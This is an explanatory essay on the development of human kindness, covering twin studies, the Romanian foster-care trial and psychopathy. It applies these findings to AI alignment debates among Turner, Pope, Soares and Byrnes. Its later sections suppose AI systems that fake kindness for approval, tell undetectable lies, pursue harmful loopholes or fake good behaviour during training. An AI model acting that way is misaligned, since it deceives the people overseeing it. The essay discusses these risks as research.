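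*Beyond culture and the family* (2020), a review of all published twin studies of human values, found that statistically significant heritability estimates ranged from 24.5 to 85.7 per cent. The environment shared by a family generally had weaker effects. A study of 399 pairs of twins aged 7 to 11 and their biological parents also found that children's values resembled their parents' mainly because of shared genes. Religious values are a partial exception. Uzefovsky and colleagues cite a study in which their heritability rose from 29 per cent in adolescence to 41 per cent in young adulthood, but the shared environment still accounted for 37 per cent of the variation.

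### Can a learned value be heritable?

Geoffrey Miller argued in 2022 that these findings contradict shard theory, which he also criticised for neglecting what human motives evolved to do. He cited a meta-analysis of 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins, in which heritability averaged 49 per cent and the family environment typically had a negligible effect. He reasoned that if genes supply only a few crude rewards and experience shapes everything else, heritability should fall as children grow up, but it often rises. He added that genetic differences between people affect the wiring of the whole cortex, and that some heritable traits, such as how people treat their own children, appear only in adulthood.

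Quintin Pope replied that he had never meant to defend a blank slate, and he roughly guessed that genes explain about half of the variation in a given trait, including values. He saw shard theory as a claim about how genes influence values, one that would rule out extreme genetic determinism but would not predict any particular heritability. Alex Turner had already made a similar point about mathematical ability, which is heritable even though evolution can hardly have built in mathematics. People might inherit better settings for learning in the brain areas that come to handle mathematics.

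Steven Byrnes answered the argument about age. Suppose a girl has inherited rewards that would make authoritarian politics appeal to her, but she has a sheltered childhood in which she never hears a case for it. She won't be authoritarian as a child. By adulthood she will have met more people and read more, so she is much more likely to have found the ideas that suit her. Byrnes also expects innate rewards to change with age, as the sex drive does at puberty.

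A small invented model shows that the reply works. Each time a child comforts someone, the value she places on other people's relief moves a tenth of the way toward the reward she gets from comforting them. This value starts at zero for every child. Half the children inherit a disposition that sets the reward at 1, and half inherit one that sets it at 0.5. Other influences add a variance of 0.03 to the value at every age.

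| Times she has comforted someone | Value with strong reward | Value with weak reward | Variance from genes | Heritability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.002 | 7% |
| 20 | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.048 | 62% |

No child in the model is born with the value, and all of them learn it in the same way, yet its heritability rises steeply with experience. A slowly maturing value specified directly by genes could produce the same figures, so we cannot tell from heritability whether people inherit a value, a reward or a rate of learning. Heritability is still evidence against any account in which all children have the same rewards and learning settings and differ only in what happens to them.

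To get further, researchers would have to find out what the relevant genes do. The learning account would gain support if the variants associated with kindness mostly altered how strongly infants react to other people's distress, and if this reaction explained their later kindness, but nobody has shown this.

Experiences that almost all children share might be essential even though the shared environment has a small effect in twin studies. If almost all parents in a study comfort their children and thank them for helping, these experiences will explain little of the variation between the children, just as genes explain little of the variation in the number of hands. Twin studies within one country also can't measure the effect of its norms of sharing, because all the twins grow up with them. To find out whether ordinary care is necessary, researchers have to study children who went without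 it.

### Foster care in Bucharest

Orphanages in Romania once housed many abandoned children, with few adults to look after them. The Bucharest Early Intervention Project, which began in 2001, is the only randomised trial of foster care as an alternative to such institutions. *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment* describes how the researchers recruited 136 children from six institutions, at an average age of 22 months. They excluded children with genetic syndromes, fetal alcohol syndrome or an unusually small or large head. They drew names from a hat to decide which half would go to foster families that the project had found and trained. The rest received care as usual. A comparison group of 72 children of the same age had always lived with their own families.

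*High-Quality Foster Care Mitigates Callous-Unemotional Traits Following Early Deprivation in Boys* (Humphreys, McGoron and colleagues, 2015) studied the children's callous-unemotional traits at about age 12. These traits include a lack of guilt and empathy and little concern for others. They were significantly stronger in children who had lived in institutions than in those who never had (Tulane University, *Don't want to raise a psychopath?*).

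The random comparison gives a more mixed result. Pasalich, Aquilina and colleagues (2023), in *Childhood Experiences of Alternative Care and Callousness/Unemotionality*, report that average scores did not differ between the two groups, but that children in care as usual had 7.20 times the odds of scoring above a cut-off for high callous-unemotional traits. If 5 per cent of the foster children had scored that high, about 27 per cent of the children in care as usual would have done so. Foster care benefited boys more than girls. The size of the effect is uncertain because each group began with fewer than 70 children, and separating boys from girls makes the groups smaller still.

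The trial probably underestimates the benefit of living in a family, because the researchers did not try to keep anyone in an institution and many of the children in care as usual later moved to families. *Early deprivation disruption of associative learning is a developmental pathway to depression* reports that by about the age of 12, children across both groups had spent between 4 and 100 per cent of their lives in institutions.

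This is the best evidence that early care affects concern for others, because the children who received it were chosen at random. It doesn't show which part of the care was responsible, since a foster family provides talk, toys, better food and a stable adult as well as rewards for being kind. Humphreys and colleagues found that the benefit to boys was associated with how caregivers responded to the children's distress, but not with how warm they were. That would make sense if children learn what distress is, and what to do about it, from having someone respond to their own. But the caregivers' responses were not randomly assigned, and children who are easy to comfort may get better responses.

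Low callousness isn't the same as kindness, either. *Links Between Callous-Unemotional Behaviors and Prosociality in Early Childhood*, a study of 309 pairs of twins, notes that the correlations between callousness and prosocial behaviour tend to be moderate. The trial supports the claim that childhood experience is part of the mechanism, but it doesn't show whether that experience builds concern by reward, by example or by sparing the child from stress.

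### Separating parents from genes

In ordinary families, parents provide both genes and upbringing. *Parental discipline and affection and children's prosocial behavior* used 9,319 pairs of twins to separate these influences. Children whose parents felt negatively about them and used harsh discipline were less prosocial, but genes largely accounted for that link. For instance, a difficult child may provoke harsh parenting. The environment the twins shared contributed mainly to the link between affectionate, non-coercive parenting and prosocial behaviour.

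Adoption provides a more direct comparison. In 2016 Luke Hyde and colleagues reported on 561 US families who had adopted children soon after birth, and whose children's birth mothers had also been assessed. Children whose birth mothers had a history of antisocial behaviour showed more callous-unemotional behaviour at 27 months, despite having little or no contact with these mothers. Children whose adoptive mothers had given them more positive reinforcement, such as praise, at 18 months showed less of this behaviour. When reinforcement was high, the birth mother's history made little difference.

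The adoptive mothers were not related to the children, so shared genes cannot explain why children who received more praise tended to be less callous. The children's own behavior might explain it, since a toddler who rarely smiles back gives an adult fewer occasions for praise and may also seem more callous later. The link with birth mothers is not purely genetic, because they also provided the environment before birth, which may have included drugs, smoking or stress. "Callous" also has a limited meaning at 27 months, when the signs include showing little guilt after misbehaving.

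Even so, the result is close to what a reward account predicts. Children differ from the start in how readily they develop concern, and encouragement matters most for those who would otherwise develop little. The study doesn't show that the praise was for kindness. Praise for putting away toys might have worked just as well, by making the adult's good opinion more valuable to the child.

### Early stress and learning from reward

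Neglect might also make a child less kind by changing how she learns. If each smile has half the usual effect on her brain, she will need many more smiles to form the same value.

The Bucharest children offer some evidence for this. *Early deprivation disruption of associative learning is a developmental pathway to depression* tested several kinds of learning in them at about age 12. Children randomly assigned to foster families responded to rewards, and picked up hidden patterns in sequences of movements, much as children raised at home did. Those assigned to care as usual did worse. These differences statistically accounted for part of the link between early deprivation and later depression and problems with other children. But the level of learning was not randomly assigned, so its link to these later problems is a correlation. Problems with other children can also come from shyness or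 poor language rather than a lack of concern.

Some studies of less extreme stress find that stressed children learn less from reward, and others find no difference. One possible reason is that a typical test combines learning what a signal means with acting on it. An experiment with 72 eight- and nine-year-olds in the American Midwest separated the two. The children first saw coloured shapes, each usually followed by something good, such as points, or something bad, such as a loud noise. Later they could choose to let the outcome happen or avoid it.

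Children who had been through more stressful events, or who felt more isolated, learned the meanings of the shapes as well as other children. But those who had both been through a lot of stress and felt very isolated made worse use of what they had learned. Researchers also tested the children's memory for the pairings to check that they hadn't forgotten them. The researchers did not assign children to stress, and parents may not have reported every stressful event.

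A child like this might know that a hug would cheer her brother up and still not give him one. In a survey of kindness, she would look the same as a child who had never learned that hugs help. But none of these experiments used another person's relief as the reward, so they are only indirect evidence about kindness. They make it plausible that experience changes how people learn as well as what they learn.

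### Losing part of the frontal lobes in infancy

If learning builds concern for others, damage to the learning system should do more harm before that learning happens than after. The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is a good place to test this because adults with damage to its lower middle part have trouble learning to win rewards for other people.

In 1999 Steven Anderson, Antonio Damasio and colleagues described two adults with prefrontal injuries from infancy. A vehicle had run over one of them, a woman of 20, when she was 15 months old. The other, a man of 23, had lost part of his right frontal lobe at three months, when surgeons removed a tumour. Both had normal intelligence and had grown up in stable homes with educated parents and siblings who behaved normally. Both stole, lied, attacked people and showed little remorse, and the woman neglected her baby's needs.

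People who suffer similar damage as adults often become irresponsible and seem to care less about others, but they can usually still explain what is right and why, whereas these two could not. When they reasoned about moral dilemmas, they thought mainly about avoiding punishment, as young children tend to. They also did poorly in a card game in which players must learn to avoid packs that lose money over time, so their trouble learning from consequences was not limited to moral matters.

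Two cases are very few, and researchers probably noticed these patients because they behaved so badly. Someone with the same injury who behaved better might never have come to a neurologist's attention. In 2004 Paul Eslinger and colleagues reviewed ten cases of early prefrontal damage and found that the outcomes seemed to depend on which part of the prefrontal cortex was injured.

Bradley Taber-Thomas and colleagues made a more systematic comparison in 2014. They asked people whether they would do things such as break a rule or hurt someone for their own benefit. People whose lower middle prefrontal cortex was damaged while they were growing up (fewer than ten people) accepted such actions more often than healthy people did. People with similar damage from adulthood rejected them about as often as healthy people did. People with psychopathy answered much like those injured while growing up.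 These were judgements about imaginary cases, and people may commit selfish acts in life that they would reject in a questionnaire.

The comparison suggests that this region matters more for acquiring concern than for keeping it once learned, at least for moral judgement. It also weakens any theory in which inherited circuits elsewhere in the brain are enough to produce concern. The injured infants presumably still had a working brainstem and hypothalamus, where Byrnes places most innate social rewards. But the injury could have prevented them from linking reward to people, planning ahead or controlling impulses, and the cases do not show which. Their parents may also have started treating them differently when they didn't respond to discipline.

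### Caring about a pain one has never felt

People born unable to feel pain, usually because of a rare mutation, have some difficulty judging other people's pain, but less than one might expect if sympathy depended on a person's own injuries. Among the 12 such people in a 2006 study by Danziger and colleagues, those with more emotional empathy rated other people's pain higher, a link that was absent in the comparison group. The people who couldn't feel pain seem to have used a general sensitivity to others' feelings to make up for never having felt it themselves.

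In 2009 Danziger and colleagues scanned the brains of 13 people born unable to feel pain while they looked at pictures of injuries and of faces in pain. The anterior insula and part of the cingulate cortex, which respond both to one's own pain and to other people's, were as active as in the comparison group. These areas can therefore be active in someone who has never felt pain, so their activity alone doesn't show that a person is reliving pain.

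This weakens a strict version of the account, in which a child's sympathy for an injured person depends entirely on memories of her own injuries. It counts less against the readout that Byrnes proposes, because other kinds of displeasure could also have trained it. The samples are small because the condition is rare, and neither study measured how much the participants helped anyone.

The rats that had never received a shock went on hurting their neighbours, so concern for others appears to have depended more on personal experience of pain in these rats than it does in humans. A human child can also develop this concern by learning from conversation that a broken arm is bad.

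### Accounts of psychopathy

People with psychopathy show little guilt or concern for others, and tend to be manipulative and impulsive. They usually know what pain is and that other people object to it, so they are the closest real equivalent to someone who has the concepts that kindness requires but lacks the motive. Researchers disagree about what is missing.

| Proposed fault | Experiment | Main difficulty |
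|---|---|---|
| Other people's distress is not unpleasant to them (James Blair) | In 1997, 18 psychopathic prisoners sweated less than 18 others at pictures of people in distress, but about as much at threatening pictures | They may have paid less attention to the people |
| They feel little fear and learn poorly from punishment (David Lykken) | In 2005, Niels Birbaumer and colleagues found that 10 psychopathic offenders knew which faces came before a painful pressure, but their bodies did not react in anticipation | Many fearless people are kind |
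| They do not notice emotional information when they are pursuing something else (Joseph Newman) | In 2010, psychopathic men in a sample of 125 prisoners reacted normally to a threat when the task made them attend to it | It is unclear why they would still not care once they had noticed |

Each proposal traces psychopathy to a different part of a reward account of kindness. Blair thinks children normally find a victim's distress unpleasant and so learn to avoid causing it, but psychopathic people lack this innate punishment. Lykken thinks the weakness is in learning. The men in Birbaumer's study had learned the facts, so predictive learning seems to have worked while the link from prediction to feeling did not. This is much like the gap between knowing what "cruel" means and not wanting to be cruel.

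Newman thinks the fault lies in attention, and some work on empathy supports this view. In 2013 Harma Meffert and colleagues scanned the brains of 18 psychopathic offenders and 26 other men as they watched films of hands touching, hitting or rejecting each other. The offenders' brains responded less in areas that are active when people have such experiences themselves. When the researchers asked them to feel what the people in the films felt, the difference became much smaller, so the offenders could respond but apparently didn't do so spontaneously.

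Most of these participants were in prison or secure hospitals, and many had used drugs or suffered head injuries, which can affect the same measurements. The diagnosis is often based partly on past crimes, so a study may partly compare people with different criminal records. In 2021 Jarkko Jalava and colleagues found that reviews of brain structure in psychopathy had reported only a small share of the negative results in the original studies. The evidence for any one fault is therefore weaker than a summary may suggest.

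More than one account may be right, because callousness seems to develop in different ways. Pasalich and colleagues describe a "primary" variant, which researchers link to an inherited weakness in emotional response, and a "secondary" variant in people who react strongly at first but learn to shut off their feelings after abuse or neglect. The secondary variant tends to involve more anxiety and trauma. The existence of two variants could explain why callousness is highly heritable in twins but also more common in children from institutions. In 2005 Essi Viding and colleagues estimated from 3,687 pairs of seven-year-old twins that genes accounted for 67 per cent of the difference between extremely callous children and the rest.

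Both Blair's and Lykken's accounts involve the amygdala, which helps people learn what predicts danger and recognise fear. If a weak amygdala were enough to cause psychopathy, destroying it should make someone callous. A rare disease destroyed the amygdala on both sides of the brain in a woman known as S.M. She feels almost no fear of outside threats and has trouble recognising it in faces, but researchers who know her describe her as friendly, not callous. In 2005, Ralph Adolphs and colleagues found that she could recognise fear when they told her to look at people's eyes. Mark Dadds and colleagues reported the same effect in callous boys the following year.

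S.M. is one person, and the disease may have spared her amygdala in early childhood, when she would have been learning to care about people. If so, her case resembles that of adults with prefrontal injuries, who keep much of what they learned before the damage. Comparing her with people who lacked a working amygdala from birth would be more informative, but there are hardly any such people.

On Blair's account, people who react more to others' distress should learn to care more about it, so unusually generous people should show stronger reactions. In 2014 Abigail Marsh and colleagues compared 19 people who had given a kidney to a stranger with 20 who had not. The right amygdala was larger in the donors and responded more to frightened faces. But the researchers scanned the donors after the operation, and the stronger response may be a result of caring about strangers, since people who care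 more may look more closely at a frightened face.

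## Does human kindness offer a model for AI?

An AI system, like a person with psychopathy, could understand people's pain without caring about it, so its builders have to give it a motive as well as knowledge. Alex Turner and Quintin Pope argued in 2022 that alignment researchers were looking for that motive in the wrong place.

Turner and Pope's main example was a well-known exercise in the field, which is to design an AI that wants to make as much diamond as possible. Diamond is easy to define, but nobody knows how to make a system care about actual diamonds rather than, say, the reading on a sensor that counts them. The proposed solutions began with an imaginary agent that has unlimited computing power, and Turner and Pope saw almost no evidence for starting there. Some people care about diamonds, and some care about one another, so something in their brains and lives must have caused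 them to. Human development is the only process known to produce highly intelligent minds that care about others, so Turner and Pope proposed studying it first.

One reader compared this to saying that nuclear forces are an untapped source of energy, which is true but useless without a way to extract it. A supporter answered that physicists had at least tried hard to harness nuclear energy, whereas few alignment researchers had seriously studied how people form values.

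### What aircraft designers learned from birds

Another reader objected that AI will not face the pressures that made empathy useful to our ancestors, so any plan that relies on empathy is naive. Defenders of the post replied that the same reasoning would rule out aeroplanes, since aeroplanes did not evolve to fly. The Wright brothers studied birds without having to repeat bird evolution. No bird can lift a tonne, but the aerodynamics that keeps a bird in the air also works for machines that carry far more.

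The comparison with flight supports the modest claim that a mechanism can work without the history that produced it, which also follows from the argument that the genome screens off evolution. But the comparison doesn't show that the mechanism will be easy to copy. Orville Wright later compared learning to fly from birds to learning a trick from a magician, because you notice the important details only once you know what to look for. The Wrights could test their ideas in a wind tunnel and see whether a glider stayed up. Kindness is harder to test, because a system that seeks only approval may behave like a kind one until behaving differently would get it more approval.

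### Ten bits of selection

People differ a great deal in how much they care about others, and critics took this as a sign that human kindness is too unreliable to learn from. The reply to them included a calculation. Choosing the kindest of 1,000 people takes

log₂(1,000) ≈ 10 bits

of selection, where one bit is enough to pick the better half of a group. Ten bits is very little, and yet the kindest person in 1,000 is much kinder than the median. If nothing could strengthen the mechanisms behind kindness any further, the argument ran, people would hardly differ.

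The arithmetic is right, but bits measure how selective a choice is, not how much kindness it gains. The table assumes that kindness follows a bell curve and shows how far above average someone must be to be chosen, in standard deviations, a measure of how much people vary.

| Selected | Bits | Distance above average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 3.1 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 20 | 4.8 |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 30 | 6.0 |

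The first ten bits of selection increase kindness more than the next twenty. We also have to identify the kindest person. If a test of kindness has a correlation of 0.5 with actual kindness, people who score 3.1 standard deviations above the mean will average only about 1.5 above it in actual kindness. The top scorers will also include people who are good at seeming kind.

Variation between people doesn't show that kindness could go beyond the human range, either. Adults differ in height by tens of centimetres, but nobody could grow to ten metres, because bones and hearts would fail long before that. But repeated selection can take a trait well past its original range. Plant breeders in Illinois began selecting maize for oil in 1896, and over about a century they raised the oil content from roughly 5 per cent to 20. Whether kindness is more like height or maize oil depends on what produces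 it. The calculation does show that the median person is a poor guide to how much kindness the human mechanism can produce.

### Soares's reply

Nate Soares (2022), in *Niceness is unnatural*, argues against the hope that AI systems will become kind much as children do. As he describes it, a young mind that grows up among others and is rewarded for treating them well might often come to care about them for their own sake. One observation in its favor is that sociopaths have not taken over the human population, perhaps because people can detect and avoid those who only pretend to care.

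He first objects that our ancestors could have gotten the benefits of kindness in other ways. Kindness presumably helped them form alliances and trust one another, but a reputation for honesty could have done the same, as could a mind whose intentions others can easily read. An AI under pressure to cooperate might therefore develop one of these instead of kindness.

Even minds that adopt some of their partners' goals can differ in many details. Soares asks how much of another's goals such a mind adopts, how long its patience lasts, what kinds of cheating it notices and how it protects itself from fakers. In humans, the answers come from our ancestry and from brains made of slow, energy-hungry neurons. Other answers might produce something we would not recognise as kindness. For instance, power might corrupt an AI differently from how it corrupts people, in a way that nobody knew to guard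 against.

Soares finds it plausible that people understand others with the same machinery they use to understand themselves. Imagining someone else's pain could then easily become painful. An AI might represent humans in a completely different way from how it represents itself, and have no single thing that corresponds to pain. If so, the same training would not give it empathy.

His last argument is about how a mind might change when it examines its own motives. Suppose an AI is nice only when a smiling person is in front of its camera. It may notice that this is inconsistent, as people do when they think about Singer's drowning child. A person might resolve the inconsistency by caring about distant people too, but the AI might instead stop caring about the person in front of it.

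The first argument is strong against the hope that kindness will emerge if AI systems are left to compete and cooperate. It is much weaker against deliberately building in a mechanism for kindness, since a designer need not accept whichever solution selection finds. Steven Byrnes made a similar point in reply. He said that shard theory is about learning within a lifetime, and that someone who understood the innate drives behind human niceness could adapt them instead of copying them exactly. He agreed with Soares that reflection could go badly wrong.

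How much the other arguments matter depends on how sensitive kindness is to its details. Suppose kindness depends on ten details, a single mistake ruins the result, and designers have a 90 per cent chance of getting each one right. They would succeed about 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰). With a 99 per cent chance for each, they would succeed about 90 per cent of the time.

Human cases suggest that kindness depends on some human traits more than others. People who have never seen a face or felt pain can still care about others, whereas damage to the frontal lobes in infancy seems to prevent concern from developing. But people born blind or unable to feel pain are like other people in nearly every other way. An AI would differ in many ways at once, so we can infer little from these cases about how different from humans it could be and still be kind.

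One commenter thought "niceness is contingent" would be a better title, because niceness appears often and reliably in nature. This is a fair criticism of the wording, but it doesn't weaken Soares's argument, since all the examples come from evolved animals with brains.

### Kindness to the weak

A sceptic in the 2022 discussion pointed out that people mostly care little about creatures much weaker than themselves. This is discouraging because a powerful AI might relate to humans somewhat as humans relate to animals. The sceptic suggested that people are kind to one another partly because they have similar amounts of power, and would not expect kindness from someone who had held absolute power all their life and learned that they could end any conflict by destroying the other side.

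Others replied that parents have enormous power over small children and usually love them, that many people care about their pets, and that some give up meat for the sake of animals they will never meet. One vegan commenter, who said that animals mattered to them as much as human children, attributed this concern to parental instincts that had spread to other creatures. These examples show that a mind can care about something much weaker than itself, but not that this is the usual result, and most people eat meat.

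Evolutionary theories help explain this mixed picture. Reciprocity gives no reason to help a creature that can never return the favour, but an inherited response to helpless babies could extend to an adopted child or a lamb. An AI designer would therefore do better to study how people come to care for the young than how they come to cooperate with equals.

One defender of the post agreed that the sceptic's tyrant would probably not be kind. A reward account would predict the same, because someone who always gets what they want by crushing others has had that behaviour rewarded thousands of times. A parent who wants a baby to stop crying usually has to find out what is wrong and fix it. The tyrant and the parent may differ in what they have learned from using power, rather than in how much power they have.

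The sceptic also suggested a less direct route to kindness. A healthy, strong person may fall ill one day, so they have a reason to support a rule that everyone matters equally. The rule also protects people who have never had any power. But an AI without such fears would lack this reason. The sceptic also noted that people can extend a rule like this in many ways.

### Evolution or a single lifetime?

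Both sides use human history to predict what AI training will produce, but they choose different parts of it. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare training to evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who found energy-rich food, but it produced people who like sweetness and invented calorie-free sweeteners. Similarly, they expect that rewarding an AI for useful behaviour will leave it with a mix of strange drives that happened to produce that behaviour.

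Pope (2022), in *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI*, argues that a human lifetime is a much better comparison. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with abilities as broad as a person's. The main differences look like this:

| | Evolution | A human lifetime | Training an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the process changes | Genes, which then build a brain that learns | Connections in a brain | Connections in an artificial network |
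| What can vary | About 3 billion letters of DNA | About 100 trillion connections | Often hundreds of billions of numbers |
| Examples to study | One human species | Billions of people | Many trained systems |
| Can researchers experiment? | Hardly, for human ancestors | To some extent | Yes |

Pope adds that evolution could not have made people value genetic fitness itself. No ancestor had the concept, so none could value fitness, and selection could not favour those who did. People can easily form concepts of food, children and friends in childhood. He gave about 60 per cent of the weight to evidence from human learning, 4 per cent to human evolution and 36 per cent to everything else, including economics and machine learning. He called these figures rough, and later wrote that he had shifted a good deal of weight to results from machine learning.

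In 2023 Pope also objected to treating contraception as a case of training that failed in a new environment. A modern woman has learned from her own rewards in the modern world since birth, rather than being trained in the Stone Age and then moved to a city. She and her Stone Age ancestor are therefore two learners with similar starting points and different experiences. This is right about learned values, but she inherited much the same reward circuits as her ancestor, and those circuits now lead to different results from those that made selection favour them.

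In comments on Pope's 2022 post, Nora Belrose and Wei Dai drew opposite lessons from human evolution. Belrose argued that evolution gave people values that are easy to learn, because food, love and revenge bring frequent feedback within a lifetime, and that since this easy route worked, alignment should be easy too. Dai thought the lesson was to choose less ambitious goals until you find one you can achieve. Evolution also had millions or billions of attempts, with little danger that any one of them would destroy everything, and AI developers may not have that safety margin.

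Dai also asked how frequent feedback could explain why some people care about the very distant future. Belrose answered that such concerns took thousands of years of culture to develop, and that developers could train an AI to imitate the human thinking behind them. Imitation would teach the AI to reason about the future as people do, but might not be enough to make it care about the future.

The lifetime comparison also has weaknesses. A reader imagined a snake with human intelligence growing up among people and going to chemistry class. Pope agreed that it would probably learn very different values, because it would lack human reward circuits. The reader thought this was hard to reconcile with giving evolution only 4 per cent. Pope replied that the figure measured how useful evolution is for predicting AI, not how much genes contribute to human values. Still, the example shows that the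 comparison leaves out the very long process of selection that shaped a child's rewards but not an AI's.

It is also hard to say what success would mean for a human lifetime. As another reader noted, if human values are whatever humans learn, then humans can't fail to learn them. But people do fail if success means wanting what their reward circuits reward. Pope's example is a button that would give someone the greatest possible reward but kill a family member they love. Most people would refuse to press it. It is reassuring that love survives this temptation, but it also means that a learner can end up wanting something other than its reward. Developers who reward an AI for helping people could likewise get an AI that wants something else.

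### Designing a reward function

If rewards and experience together produce values, developers might choose rewards that lead to kindness. In Byrnes's account, as Asterisk describes it, a mostly inherited "steering subsystem" supplies the goals and rewards for the parts of the brain that learn. In an AI built on the same plan, programmers would write the steering subsystem. Its core would be a reward function, a rule that scores what happens.

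In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (July 2026), Byrnes asks what that rule should contain. He assumes that someone has already built a powerful AI that learns roughly as the brain does and pursues its rewards ruthlessly. Today's language models don't quite fit this description. In another post that month, Byrnes argued that they still get most of their power from imitation, not reinforcement learning.

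He would start with the sympathy and approval rewards from his account of the human brain, and leave out the two kinds of reward that concern enemies. In the simplified formula for his proposed circuit (reward = *p* × *f* × *a*), *f*, the measure of friendship, would never go below zero. The girl in the example got a reward of +0.30 when a boy who bullied her was hurt, because *f* was −0.5, but with *f* at +0.5 she would get −0.30. She could still stand up to him out of sympathy for his victims.

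Sympathy reward is not safe by itself. In Byrnes's example, an AI that wanted only to increase pleasure might strap everyone to a table and give them heroin. He hopes approval reward would prevent this by leading the AI to respect what people want and take pride in doing so.

To build this, developers would need to identify the AI's concepts of human feelings, which is the grounding problem again. They would also have to make the AI pay attention to people, perhaps by making that rewarding too. The AI could learn sympathy from videos, but it would need to interact with living people to learn to want approval. Unlike the parents of teenagers, developers could choose whose approval it wanted.

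Byrnes then lists what could go wrong.

An AI might direct its kindness at the wrong things. It might care as little about people as people do about bacteria, or it might care so much about teddy bears that it gives them resources that humans need.

Byrnes says that when he is tempted to lie, he imagines being found out and feeling ashamed. That fear might not restrain a far more intelligent AI, which could think of lies that nobody would ever discover. But Byrnes also worries about being caught in lies that the other person wouldn't mind, and he is hardly bothered when he annoys someone by disagreeing openly. He concludes that he is mainly protecting his picture of himself as honest. He thinks such pride could survive a huge difference in power, but only if the AI's designers set it up correctly.

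**One motive can undermine another.** An AI that wants people to feel pleasure and also respects social norms might slowly change the norms until they allow giving people heroin. It might also foresee this change and disapprove of it. Byrnes considers such a change a real danger but no longer thinks it makes the approach impossible in principle.

**When to stop learning.** If the AI keeps learning from labelled examples of good and bad, new technology will eventually create situations in which the labels no longer match what its designers meant. If it stops, its concepts will keep changing and the old lessons may lose their meaning. The imprinting gosling in Byrnes's example has a similar problem if its learned response stays fixed while its mother ages. Byrnes leans toward continued learning, partly because people already live that way.

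How the AI comes to be proud of honesty also matters. A man might become a proud wine expert because people he admires love wine, or because he loves it himself and so comes to admire other experts. Byrnes prefers the second route for AI. A system that wants a particular person's approval will probably learn to seem honest before it becomes honest. He would instead make confusion unpleasant and understanding pleasant, hoping that the AI would come to take pride in finding the truth and explaining it.

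His favourite plan is for an AI of this kind to work out how to protect the world from dangerous AI and discuss the options with people. He expects the plan to fail, but thinks the alternatives are worse. He appears to have written a comment under an earlier post, *6 reasons why alignment is hard discourse seems alien* (2025), saying that he doesn't mean to present approval reward as a sure solution.

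He next wants to study why people's personalities differ. Some people care about the truth or respect others' wishes much more than most, and he suspects that differences in the strength of their innate drives explain a good part of this. Programmers could use a theory of those differences to work out which settings to change. No such theory exists yet, and twin studies alone cannot produce one.

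### Would a safe AI have to be kind?

Developers may not need to reproduce human kindness. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that an AI's motives and concepts need not be especially human, as long as they lead to safe behaviour whenever the AI actually has a chance to do something dangerous. An AI that would not deceive or seize control could meet this standard without caring how anyone feels.

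This target is easier in one respect, because the AI doesn't need to have the right feelings about everyone in every possible future. But the essay acknowledges that familiar problems remain. An AI with long-term goals might look for a harmful plan that its principles don't forbid, which alignment researchers call the "nearest unblocked strategy". A rule against lying, for example, wouldn't stop an AI from harming people without lying, but caring about them would give it a reason not to harm them at all. An AI with such goals might also fake good behaviour during training.
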